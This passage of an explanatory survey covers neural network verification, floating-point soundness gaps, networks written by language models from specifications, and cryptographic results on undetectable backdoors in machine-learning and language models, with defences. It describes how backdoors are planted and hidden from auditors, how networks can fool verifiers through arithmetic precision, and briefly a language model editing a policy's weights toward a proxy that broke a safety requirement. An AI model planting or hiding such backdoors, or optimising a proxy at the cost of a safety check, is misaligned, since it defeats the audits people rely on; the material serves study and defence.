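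The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics chips. It decided 3,164 of the questions, about 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, decided 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

That 94% is a poor guide to how often a verifier would succeed on a network that an engineer wants to use, because some of the organisers' benchmarks leave out the easy questions, while others include many with counterexamples that simple attacks can find. On a benchmark drawn from image classifiers that researchers had trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN decided only 38 of 60. Such training also reduces accuracy. One of these networks classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove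 for only 66.0% that the answer was right and would stay right if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights and classifies photographs. But a network's size matters less than the set of inputs that the proof has to cover, and for large networks this set is usually tiny. In one benchmark of indoor scenes, the proof only has to cover camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. Transformers are also still hard. One benchmark consists of two transformers that classify small images. They have only two and three layers, and use a simpler operation in place of the standard layer normalisation. The smaller Gemma 3 model in the last section has 26 layers and more than ten thousand times as many weights.

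The competition has started to cover properties of pairs of runs, a class that includes non-interference. Its older specification format could not describe two runs of the same network, but the 2026 format can, and new questions about the ACAS Xu networks use it.

A tool's verdict is also weaker evidence than a certificate. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verdict of "proved" usually comes without a proof that another program could check. The organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance, so they can catch a false verdict of "proved" only if another tool finds a counterexample. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or without a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result and the fourth-placed tool had 94. To catch more errors, the competition includes some networks with hidden counterexamples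 and others built from logic puzzles with known answers. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

### Proofs about numbers the computer doesn't use

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, using real numbers with unlimited precision. The computer that runs the network usually works in float32, which keeps 24 significant binary digits of each number and rounds after every operation. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions, which software often sets for speed. For example, float32 can't store 16,777,217 (2^24 + 1), so 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 leaves 1.

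These small errors can make a property that was proved for a formula false for the code that computes it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of the ReLU. Its formula, x/(|x| + 1), never falls as x rises. But in float32, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while a slightly larger input of about 15.000003 gives a smaller output, about 0.93749994.

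An attacker can exploit the gap between a network's exact output and the output it produces when deployed. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the order or precision of the computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. Even a verifier that allows for rounding in its own calculations can be misled, because it bounds only the exact output.

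Rounding complicates the scoring of the verification competition. Earlier editions allowed a counterexample to miss the conditions slightly, so a tool that had proved a property and a tool that had "refuted" it could both be right. In 2026 a counterexample had to meet the input conditions exactly, and the organisers computed its output with one fixed version of the software. They accept that borderline cases may still depend on the version chosen.

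One alternative is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues tested eight tools for checking ordinary software on 912 pieces of neural network code in C, all with known answers. These tools take rounding into account. On average, they gave the right verdict on 11% of the pieces and the wrong one on 3%. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time, and the largest network had only about 170,000 weights. Giving the tools code for mathematical functions they didn't support helped very little.

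### Networks written from a specification

Researchers can also build networks in which rounding never happens, instead of proving more about rounding. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Spec2Weights* using *weight-space programming*, in which a language model sets a network's weights directly, without training. The language model received a plain-language specification and a fixed architecture, and wrote a short Python program that filled in every weight.

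The float-safety theorem is easiest to follow with whole numbers. Each unit has a total, which is the sum of the absolute values of its constant and of each weight times its input. If this total is at most 2^24 for every allowed input, no partial sum can exceed 2^24 in absolute value, whatever the order of the additions. Float32 stores each of these sums exactly, so the network gives the same result as it would in exact arithmetic. For example, a unit with weights 3 and −2, a constant of 1 and inputs up to 100 has a total of at most 300 + 200 + 1 = 501, well within the limit. The theorem also covers fractions such as 3/16, if the total is counted in units of the smallest fraction needed.

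If every layer meets this condition, running the network on all the allowed inputs is a proof that holds for any order of additions. No network with a fixed set of inputs had a total above about 2.1 million. The theorem assumes the computer uses float32 or a more precise format throughout, which many chips don't do by default because shorter formats are faster.

The theorem would be of little use for most trained networks. Even a simple weight such as 0.01 is a problem, because float32 stores it as 5,368,709/2^29, and multiplying that by an input of 4 brings the total to more than 21 million in units of 1/2^29. A few of the written networks also use such weights. For those, the paper calculates the largest possible rounding error and compares it with the distance between the exact result and the decision threshold. This method could in principle work for trained networks too.

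The first group of 15 networks included an adder for binary numbers, a Sudoku checker, a chess program that only detects check, and a network that finds genes in DNA. Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified 12 as exact on every input in a stated set. One of the 12, which calculates the day of the week, needed a correction first. The language model had written 4 for a constant that should have been 5, so every answer was off by one day. The remaining three are a tax calculator, certified to within $1.90, and two networks that work on noisy signals, where no exact answer exists.

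None of these certificates took more than about a minute, although some of the input sets are very large. There are 10^16 possible 16-digit card numbers. The certifier for the checksum network processes them digit by digit and keeps only the distinct states that the hidden units can reach, of which there are 145. A routing network accepts 2^32 addresses, but its weights on 12 of the 32 address bits are all zero, so the certifier needs to try only 2^20 patterns. This is the missing-path argument from the first section, with zero weights in place of missing connections.

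The certificates also caught errors that random testing missed. For four networks, the researchers changed one weight at a time and found 567 changes that made a network inexact. Random tests with 20,000 inputs missed 42 of these. For the routing network, the tests missed 29 of 158, because a single route may cover only a small part of the address space.

### Exact up to 4,096

A network that finds shortest paths shows what a certificate can add to tests. It works on a map of points joined by roads whose lengths are whole numbers from 1 to 5. The network stores a closeness for each point, initially 4,096 for the starting point and 0 for all others. In each round, it sets each point's closeness to the largest of the point's current closeness and each neighbour's closeness minus the length of the road between them. After enough rounds, it subtracts each point's closeness from 4,096 to get that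 point's distance from the starting point, so a closeness of 4,084 means a distance of 12.

To certify this, the researchers checked that the network's update takes the larger of two numbers for all of the roughly 17 million pairs that could occur. The rest follows by induction, because if the closeness values are right after one round, they are right after the next. The proof therefore covers maps of every size. It also shows that the network wrongly reports every distance above 4,096 as 4,096, because closeness cannot fall below 0. On a chain of roads each of length 5, the network gives the correct distance of 4,095 for point 819, but it gives 4,096 for point 820, which is at distance 4,100.

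The researchers predicted this failure before running the network, and it happened exactly where they expected. The network had passed every test on maps of up to 200 points, where no distance can exceed 995. A tester could have found the error with a long enough chain, but would first have had to suspect it. The result also depends on the number format. The common 16-bit formats cannot store 4,091, so with the same weights the network is wrong from the first road of length 5.

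### Thirty fresh specifications

The original 15 tasks are familiar, so the language model could have memorized solutions to some of them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore used a random generator to make 30 new specifications: ten checksums, ten routing tables, five calendars and five tax schedules. A fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5 wrote each network without being allowed to run it, and only the first submission counted. The networks for all 25 checksums, routing tables and calendars were certified exact.

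The five tax networks were within $0.11 of the correct tax at every whole dollar of income up to $2 million, though none was exact to the cent. This met the $1 limit that the researchers had set beforehand. However, the test used one particular order of additions, and only one of the five has a proof that it stays within $1 for every order. A much smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, passed on 23 of the 30 specifications, and on 25 when it could think for longer and run its own code.

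This is good evidence that a language model can write small exact networks for new versions of familiar rules. There is little evidence for anything broader, because the specifications came from only four families and the instructions hinted at a useful construction. The paper doesn't certify any transformers. It also points out that an ordinary program is simpler than a network for a rule on its own, and that a certificate is as easy to get for the wrong specification as for the right one.

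### The comparison with training

For ten tasks, the researchers also trained networks with the same architectures by gradient descent, the usual method, which adjusts weights in small steps. They tried several learning rates and versions four times as wide, then trained three times with the best setting.

| Task | Written network | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Card-number checksum | 100% | 49.3–51.0% (chance: 50%) |
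| Day of the week, in centuries left out of training | 100% | 6.7–15.4% (chance: 14.3%) |
| Distances in mazes three times as wide as in training | 100% | 0.005–0.15% |
| Check in chess | 100% | 88.9–89.1% |
| Network routing | 100% | 98.2–98.5% |
| Sudoku validity | 100% | 100% |
| Hydrogen atoms in a molecule | 100% | 100% |

The comparison is uneven because the language model was given the rule, while the trained networks had only examples. The checksum is especially hard to learn from examples. One in ten random numbers is valid, and knowing all but one of the digits doesn't change those odds. A network that has learned part of the rule therefore does no better than one that has learned none of it, which makes the rule hard to learn in small steps.

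Some weights in the day-of-week network have no cause in the training data, contrary to the first section's claim that every trained weight has one. The network has a separate input for each possible leading digit pair of the year, and the researchers trained it on dates from 1900 to 2099. The inputs for other centuries were always zero, so their weights had no effect on the training error. In a check with one standard training method, these weights ended exactly at their random starting values. This matters to anyone who wants to read trained weights, because the network still uses them to compute the day for a date in 1750.

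Bhattacharjee and colleagues scored the trained networks on test sets but did not apply the same certificates to them. On most tasks the trained networks failed some tests, which is enough to show that they are not exact. The trained Sudoku networks got all 12,000 test grids right, but there are about 2·10^77 ways to fill a grid, and nobody knows whether the networks are right on all of them.

The written Sudoku network has a certificate because its weights match a known template. Trained weights would not match the template even if they computed the same function, though a general verifier might still be able to certify them. The comparison therefore shows that training on examples often produced worse networks, but it doesn't show that an accurate trained network is harder to certify than a written one. Running a competition verifier on both Sudoku networks would be a good first test of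 that. According to the paper, its certificates need little computation because written weights are simple numbers and few of the hidden states are reachable, which suggests that trained weights would be harder to certify.

### Policies and their surroundings

Some safety properties concern sequences of actions. A robot's controller, or *policy*, chooses an action in each situation, and a single action may be harmless even though the sequence ends in a crash. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write policy networks, then checked those networks inside a formal model of their surroundings, which lists the possible states and the probability of each next state after each action. A property might be that the robot has at least a 99% probability of reaching its goal without colliding.

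The checker starts in the first state, gets the policy's action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this until it finds no new states. It then computes the probability that the policy meets the requirement, up to a small numerical error, instead of estimating it from simulated runs. In all 18 runs, across two language models and three environments, the first policy reached the highest probability any policy could achieve.

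The check proved useful on a harder requirement about fuel reserves. All six runs ended with a policy that met it, but during one run the language model edited the weights so that the policy would agree more often with a list of optimal actions. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the policy no longer met the requirement. The language model repaired the policy after one round of feedback from the checker. High agreement with the list was a poor guide to safety here, since a few bad decisions in the wrong states were enough to break the requirement.

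The check depends only on the policy's choices, so reordering or rescaling hidden units cannot affect the result. It works equally well for trained policies, which the checking tool was originally built for. It is limited by the number of states and the accuracy of the formal model. If the real robot can slip on a wet floor but the model doesn't include wet floors, the computed probability doesn't apply.

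### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

Understanding how a trained network works may make it possible to avoid checking exponentially many cases. In the earlier example with 30 inputs, noticing that the network treats them separately reduced a billion cases to 60. Jason Gross (not the Gross who wrote the policy study), Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list, and proved lower bounds on each one's accuracy across all possible lists.

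The simplest proof is to run the model on every list. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. A shorter proof uses the mechanism, in which the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and the rest of the network copies the number with the most weight. We can check both facts from the weight matrices, without going through every list, and then bound how much the other numbers in a list could disturb the result.

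The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and compared the length of each proof with the bound it gave. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a tighter bound. This makes proof length a possible test of an explanation. If someone claims to know how a network works, their account should make it possible to prove something about its behaviour with less computation than trying every input.

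The main obstacle was the part of the weights that the explanation left out. These remainders looked like noise and had little effect in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all their effects add up. The interval method had a similar problem when it allowed h1 and h2 to both be 1. As these worst-case errors accumulate, a short proof may guarantee an accuracy much lower than the model's actual accuracy.

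Later work has extended the approach to other small networks. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2025), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, a generalisation of the modular addition in the first section. Their explanation of how the networks do this led to a proof that took about 30% as long as trying every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. They could not get any useful guarantee from the explanations in earlier papers, which had seemed convincing. That is a good reason to ask for proofs, though these networks are tiny and their tasks have simple mathematical definitions.

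### Properties without a formula

Every method here needs a precise statement of the property, and such statements are hard to write for language. The competition's safeNLP benchmark illustrates the progress so far. In one part, a small network with 128 hidden units has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each question into a list of 30 numbers, which the network takes as input. The proposers made variants of each question by changing letters or words or by paraphrasing it, and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting points. The verifier has to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

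A proof of this kind covers the small network, but not the language model that produces the numbers. The box may also contain points that match no sentence, and may leave out paraphrases that nobody generated. Even a perfect proof would show only that the system recognises the question, not that a chatbot then answers it truthfully.

Nobody has yet written a formula for "does not deceive". A condition on inputs and outputs is not enough, because the same false sentence can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another, depending on what the model takes to be true and what it is trying to make the user believe. A formula about the internals would have to specify which activations represent those things in every conversation the proof covers. Researchers can look for such activations by experiment, but they do not have the definition that a verifier needs.

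## Proofs that inspection can miss a planted behaviour

A formal verifier needs a property to prove. An auditor who suspects sabotage may not have one, because only the saboteur knows which inputs trigger the planted behaviour. The auditor can still try to judge whether an honest trainer would have produced a network like this one. For some kinds of network, cryptographers have proved that no auditor can reliably tell, even by inspecting every weight.

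### What the inspector is allowed to see

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company returns an accurate network with a *backdoor*, a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs known to whoever planted it. Anyone with the company's secret key can change a few minor details of an application and get it approved.

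Honest training and its dishonest version both use random numbers, so each can produce many different networks. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm, given a network from one of the two, can identify which one produced it much more accurately than by guessing. (An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.) *Black-box undetectability* means that this holds for algorithms with only black-box access to the network, and *white-box undetectability* means that it holds even for algorithms with white-box access.

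The black-box result covers any network and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. It means that no efficient tester can find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original. An auditor with the weights is much better off because, according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the planted mechanism stays explicit in the weights, where inspection easily finds it. The black-box theorem is therefore a reason to give auditors white-box access.

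The white-box result is much narrower, covering two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen weights. The dishonest company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To detect this, an auditor would have to solve problems that cryptographers believe are hard. One is the *planted clique* problem, which is like finding a group of mutual friends that someone has hidden in a large random network of friendships.

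The theorem also limits the verifiers in the last section. Suppose that honest training in one of these classes produced networks that are robust to small input changes. A sound verifier could never prove that a backdoored network is robust, because the claim would be false. If the verifier could efficiently prove that the honest networks are robust, it could be used to detect backdoors, which the theorem rules out.

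The key's usefulness is less clear. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the 2022 paper never compared what the key allows with what an outsider could do without it. For one of the two white-box constructions, they report that an outsider can efficiently find stronger attacks than the key provides. The undetectability proof still stands, but the key to that construction gives its holder no real advantage. An auditor could show that such a network is unsafe by attacking it, whether or not it contained a planted backdoor.

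### Obfuscated networks and noisy ones

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to deeper networks by assuming that honest developers obfuscate every network before releasing it, to protect trade secrets and private training data. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can follow how it works. The theorem needs *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which means that no efficient test can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that have the same size and compute the same function. If such obfuscation exists, and so do functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, a dishonest developer can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor whatever the training method. Catching some of the triggered inputs wouldn't help anyone make new ones.

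Even the honest networks in this theorem are obfuscated and unreadable, so the theorem does not affect an auditor who refuses obfuscated networks. Bogdanov and colleagues call these networks contrived and the obfuscation far from practical. The result also has little to do with learning, because the obfuscation is a method for Boolean circuits and would make a handwritten program just as hard to audit.

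Kalavasis and colleagues extend their result to language models by further assuming that a suitable way of hiding messages in text exists. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* also reviews a transformer backdoor construction with a weaker guarantee. No efficient algorithm can find an input that activates the backdoor, even when given the weights, but the backdoor is not fully white-box undetectable. An auditor might therefore detect the backdoor without learning what activates it, which would be enough to reject the model.

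Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, study backdoors planted in image classifiers that have already been trained. Such a classifier is a single fixed network, so there is no standard distribution of honest networks to compare it with. They instead use the original classifier with random noise added to some of its weights as the honest reference. If the original is confident enough on nearly all inputs and the noise is small enough, the noise changes almost no predictions. They prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from this reference with more than a vanishing advantage over guessing. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve Sparse PCA, the problem of detecting slight extra variation along an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates.

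They argue that any sound detector must clear the noisy reference, since it behaves like the original. But an auditor doesn't have to clear every harmless classifier. Developers rarely have a reason to publish a classifier with noise added to its weights, so an auditor could reject every file that seems to contain added noise or differs from a trusted copy of the original. The theorem doesn't show that such files are hard to detect.

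The guarantee also describes what happens as layers get wider but doesn't specify how quickly, so it gives no odds for any particular network. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the noisy reference version of ResNet-18, a common design, classified 86.8% of images correctly, while the backdoored version averaged 78.3%. Measuring accuracy would often be enough to tell these two versions apart, but for a vision transformer the gap was only 0.2 percentage points.

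### When unlimited computing power doesn't help

These white-box results concern *computational* undetectability. The honest and planted networks may come from very different distributions, but finding the difference would take too long. With *statistical* undetectability the two distributions nearly coincide, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power can do little better than guess. Bogdanov and colleagues prove this for deep networks that meet three constraints:

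- The first layer has far fewer outputs than inputs. Its weights are random numbers from a bell curve, and training never changes them.
- The rest of the network is *bi-Lipschitz*, which means that a small change in what enters it cannot cause a very large change in the output, and a large change cannot cause a very small one.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightness from 0 to 255.

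The second constraint excludes the ordinary ReLU, which turns all negative numbers into zero. It also excludes any later layer with fewer outputs than inputs, which rules out most classifiers because they must end in a small number of labels. Ordinary language models fail the first constraint because training sets their first layer too. A network that meets all three constraints can still be useful. The paper's example turns small pictures of clothing into lists of numbers, from which a simple classifier identifies the type of clothing with about 89% accuracy, compared with at most about 84% for purely linear models.

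The planted behaviour is narrow. For any input, the holder of the secret can produce a distant input that gets nearly the same output. A system that detects changes to an image by comparing outputs could therefore miss one. But the secret determines the second input, and the holder can't use the secret to make the network give a chosen output. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could hide stronger forms of control.

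Honest networks also contain such pairs. Suppose a first layer computes a randomly weighted sum of 100 input values, each 0 or 1. There are about 1.3·10^30 possible combinations of values, and their sums typically fall in a range about 80 wide, so two of the sums must be less than 10^−28 apart. However, as the number of input values grows, no known efficient method finds pairs nearly that close. (If the values could be any real numbers, simple algebra would find two combinations with exactly the same sum, which is why the third constraint matters.) Honest and dishonest trainers therefore differ mostly in what they know, which inspecting the weights cannot reveal.

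*Total variation distance* measures how close the two distributions are. It is the largest gap that any test can achieve between its probability of flagging a planted network and its probability of flagging an honest one. Suppose the distance is 0.1 and a test flags honest networks with probability p. It then flags planted ones with probability at most p + 0.1. If both kinds are equally likely, the chance of a correct verdict is at most

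½·(p + 0.1) + ½·(1 − p) = 0.55.

No test can therefore be right more than 55% of the time. A test that wrongly flags 5% of networks without a planted behaviour would catch at most 15% of those with one.

For a first layer with n inputs and m outputs, the distance is about √(m/n), leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, that gives 0.1. To measure how much the secret is worth, Bogdanov and colleagues take the smallest output gap that an efficient outsider can achieve and divide it by the largest gap between the holder's pairs. If certain lattice problems are as hard as modern cryptography assumes, this *backdoor strength* is at least about

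2^(n/m) / (√(n·m)·β),

where β is the distortion that the later layers add. Without distortion, the same sizes give 2^100/1,000, or about 10^27. Depth weakens this guarantee. The paper uses a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 and can add a factor of 100 to β in each layer. Ten layers would leave a guaranteed strength of about 10^7, and 14 would leave none.

The bound on detection is nearly tight. The sum of the squared first-layer weights is slightly smaller in a planted network, and a test of this sum has an advantage of about √(m/n). That is weak evidence about one network, but an auditor could combine the evidence from many hundreds of separately trained networks from the same company.

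The theorem's guarantee is much weaker for small networks. In the clothing example, n is 784 and m is 256, so √(m/n) is about 0.57. Again leaving out constants, the bound would allow a test to be right up to 79% of the time. In separate single-layer experiments, the secret was roughly a billion times better than anything three search algorithms found. Those experiments used settings the theorem doesn't cover, where a powerful enough test could tell the networks apart. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that every efficient test would still fail, but they haven't proved it.

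### From these theorems to auditing in general

These theorems don't prove that learned networks can't be audited. They all assume a malicious trainer or supplier, and each white-box result also needs a particular class of honest networks for the planted ones to blend into. The theorems don't cover faults that arise in honest training. Nobody has deliberately hidden those faults, but an auditor may still fail to find them.

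Auditors also have tasks other than recognising planted networks. If a verifier proves that an output stays below a limit on every input in a set, the proof holds even if the trainer was malicious. The same is true of a proof from the graph that Bob's data cannot reach Alice's reply. A backdoor in the graph itself is at least in a part that people can read. Backdoors are also harder to hide in a network written from a specification by a fixed template, because there are no random numbers to tamper with and any weight that departs from the template stands out.

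The theorems show that an auditor with all the weights cannot always tell whether the trainer planted a backdoor. When that risk matters, the client has to control part of the training process or make any backdoor useless without finding it.

### Checking the source of randomness

In the theorem by Bogdanov and colleagues, the dishonest training run differs from the honest one only in how the trainer produces the random numbers for the first layer. The client, instead of the trainer, could draw those numbers and send them to the trainer. Since training never changes this layer, the client could check that the finished network still contains them. In the clothing example, the client would compare 256·784 = 200,704 numbers.

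The trainer would then be as unable as everyone else to find close pairs, because finding them for an honestly drawn layer is infeasible under the cryptographic assumption. The client would also have to check that the later layers are bi-Lipschitz, since they could otherwise merge distant inputs themselves. This check can be done quickly from the weight matrices. Under the theorem's assumptions, the two checks would rule out the planted behaviour it describes. The trainer could still plant some other behaviour through the training data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would stay hidden.

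If the trainer has already delivered the network, the client could add fresh noise to the first layer, where the secret relies on a nearly exact cancellation. With 10,000 inputs, noise of about 1% of a typical weight would shift each of the sums that should cancel by about 1, which would destroy most of the holder's advantage. The client would have to test how much this reduces accuracy.

Goldwasser and colleagues had already suggested controlling the randomness as a defence against their own white-box backdoors. The client could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them together, so long as at least one is honest. If training goes on to change the random weights, the client also needs proof that the whole run followed the agreed procedure, which takes considerably more work to produce than the training itself. Goldwasser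 and colleagues warn that this approach only suits clients who are buying computing power. A client who hires a company for its expertise lets it choose the procedure, so there may be no agreed procedure to check against.

Controlling the randomness would not defend against the attacks in the other two results. Choudhary and colleagues assume that the attacker edits the weights after training, and in the result by Kalavasis and colleagues, the obfuscation step can hide the backdoor.

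### Removing a backdoor without finding it

More training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor, since the 2022 paper shows that some black-box undetectable backdoors survive it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) instead try to remove backdoors without having to detect them. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them and does no harm if there are none.

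They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add 30 and 45, we pick a random number, say 80, and ask the program for 30 + 80 (which is 10), then 45 − 80 (which is 65), and then 10 + 65, which gives 75. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If we repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common result, the chance of a wrong answer soon becomes very small, and we don't need to know which inputs were faulty.

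The 2024 paper applies this idea to networks that are accurate on average but may be corrupt on inputs the attacker chooses. To find the correct output for a suspect input, the defender queries the network on random inputs that look like ordinary data, most of which must be clean, and works out the answer from the results. Adding noise to the suspect input and taking a vote over the outputs would be less safe, because an attacker can also corrupt all the nearby inputs.

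The method needs only black-box access to the network and assumes nothing about it that the defender can't check directly, but it does make assumptions about the true labels. If the labels are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs, the defender can get a clean prediction for any given input. If they are close to what the paper calls a Fourier-heavy function, a class that includes shallow decision trees, the defender can produce a clean model. In both cases, the result is nearly the same whether or not the original network had a backdoor. It is accurate on average but may be wrong on a particular input.

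These are strong guarantees for simple tasks. Nobody has shown that the correct answer to a question put to a chatbot is close to a low-degree polynomial in any set of variables. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work in practice.

Another option is to check each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses an honest function from some class, and the trigger is then drawn at random. The attacker replaces the honest function with a backdoored one from the same class, which gives a different answer on the trigger but differs on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives a full description of a function and one input, and has to say whether they are the honest function with a random input or the backdoored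 function with the trigger. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who knew it from the start could choose an honest function that already had an odd exception there, and the two cases could look identical.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's probability of error is roughly proportional to d·ε, up to the 50% expected from guessing. Here d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For rules like "approve if income is above some threshold", d is 1, because no such rule approves the lower of two incomes and rejects the higher. The defender learns the right answer from other inputs, then compares it with the function's answer. A rare backdoor is easier to defend against in this setting because it corrupts fewer of the examples the defender learns from.

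Christiano and colleagues prove that, for defenders with realistic computing power, any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. They also prove that no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if indistinguishability obfuscation and some standard cryptography exist. That class includes the circuits behind ordinary software, so the limit again doesn't come from learning. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender can check an input in the time it takes to run the tree once, which is faster than learning the function again from examples.

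## Experiments with sparsely connected models

A trainer who can hide a mechanism in the weights can also try to make the weights easy to read, for example by allowing the network fewer connections. In an ordinary, or *dense*, transformer, nearly every weight is non-zero, so each unit is connected to many others, and superposition lets many concepts share the same units. If most weights had to be zero, the network could not spread a concept so widely, and a person might be able to trace a behaviour from input to output by hand.

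### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small sparse transformers on Python code at OpenAI. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually kept fewer weights, until the sparsest models had about 1 non-zero weight in 1,000. A weight set to zero could return if a later step made it large enough, so training determined which connections remained, and the result is a learned topology in the sense of the first section.

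To test whether the models were readable, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one task, a line of code opens a string with a single or double quotation mark, and the model has to close it with the same kind. In another, the correct next token depends on whether the program created a variable as a set or a string.

For each task, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest part of the network that could do it alone. They trained an on/off switch for every node to keep both the error and the number of active nodes low. A node is a single neuron or a single channel that a layer reads from or writes to. This method is also called pruning, but it is done separately for each task and leaves the model itself unchanged. Disabling a node is called *ablation*. They used *mean ablation*, which freezes the node at its average value over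 the training text, so that it no longer responds to the input but the rest of the network still receives a typical value from it.

The circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted text equally well. They were also necessary for the tasks, since performance fell sharply when the researchers disabled only the circuit. Making the network wider without adding non-zero weights improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller.

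### Closing a string

The circuit for closing quotes is small enough to describe in full. It relies on an attention head. Each earlier position in the text supplies a *key* and a *value*, and the current position supplies a *query*. The head gives more weight to positions whose keys match the query, and copies their values.

- In the first layer, one neuron responds to any quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
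- In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second neuron's output as its value.
- At the end of the string, the query has a constant positive value. The head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which makes the matching closing mark more likely.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so an auditor checking what else they do would have only 32 more to inspect. Gao and colleagues think someone could have worked out this circuit without knowing the task in advance. Some but not all of its nodes kept the same meaning across the whole training text.

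### A failure predicted from the wiring

In another task, the model must close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list sits inside another list. In the circuit, each opening bracket activates a detector. An attention head then averages the detector's activation over the text so far by attending equally to every token. When the average is high, which indicates nesting, a second head makes two closing brackets more likely.

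Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the result depends on the length of the text. Suppose the second head switches on above 0.15 (the numbers here are invented). A flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.1, and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the model gets both right. But a nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens gives 0.05, and the model should mistake it for a flat one. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment above a flat list should make the model mistake the list for a nested one.

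Both predicted mistakes occurred in the full model as well as in the extracted circuit. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. The correct predictions are much better evidence than a low error on the original task, because they were about inputs that had not been used to find the circuit.

The published diagram of this circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 connections, but it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, and the researchers removed some redundant parts by hand. They doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without examples of the task. They chose the three circuits they studied closely because these looked simple, and spent about a working day on each.

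### The price of sparse training

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas the 26-layer Gemma 3 model described earlier has about a billion weights. They do not expect this method to produce a readable frontier model, and suggest two more modest uses. Developers could build readable models up to about the level of GPT-3 (OpenAI's large model of 2020) to learn what kinds of circuit to look for elsewhere. Or they could train a sparse model on a narrow subject, such as deception, and couple it to the dense model they want to understand.

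A first attempt at coupling a sparse model to a dense one used *bridges*, which are learned maps that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. Changing the sparse model's channel that records the type of quotation mark, then translating that change into the dense model, made the dense model much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar test on colons at the end of a line had a weaker effect. The two models seem to share some structure, but two hand-picked channels are little evidence about the rest of it.

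### Circuits that pruning can create

In February 2026, a researcher on a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, another AI developer, published a replication using models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but the reduction was weaker and less consistent on the third. The circuits also looked readable, but they were often unfaithful, meaning that they did not match what the whole model computed.

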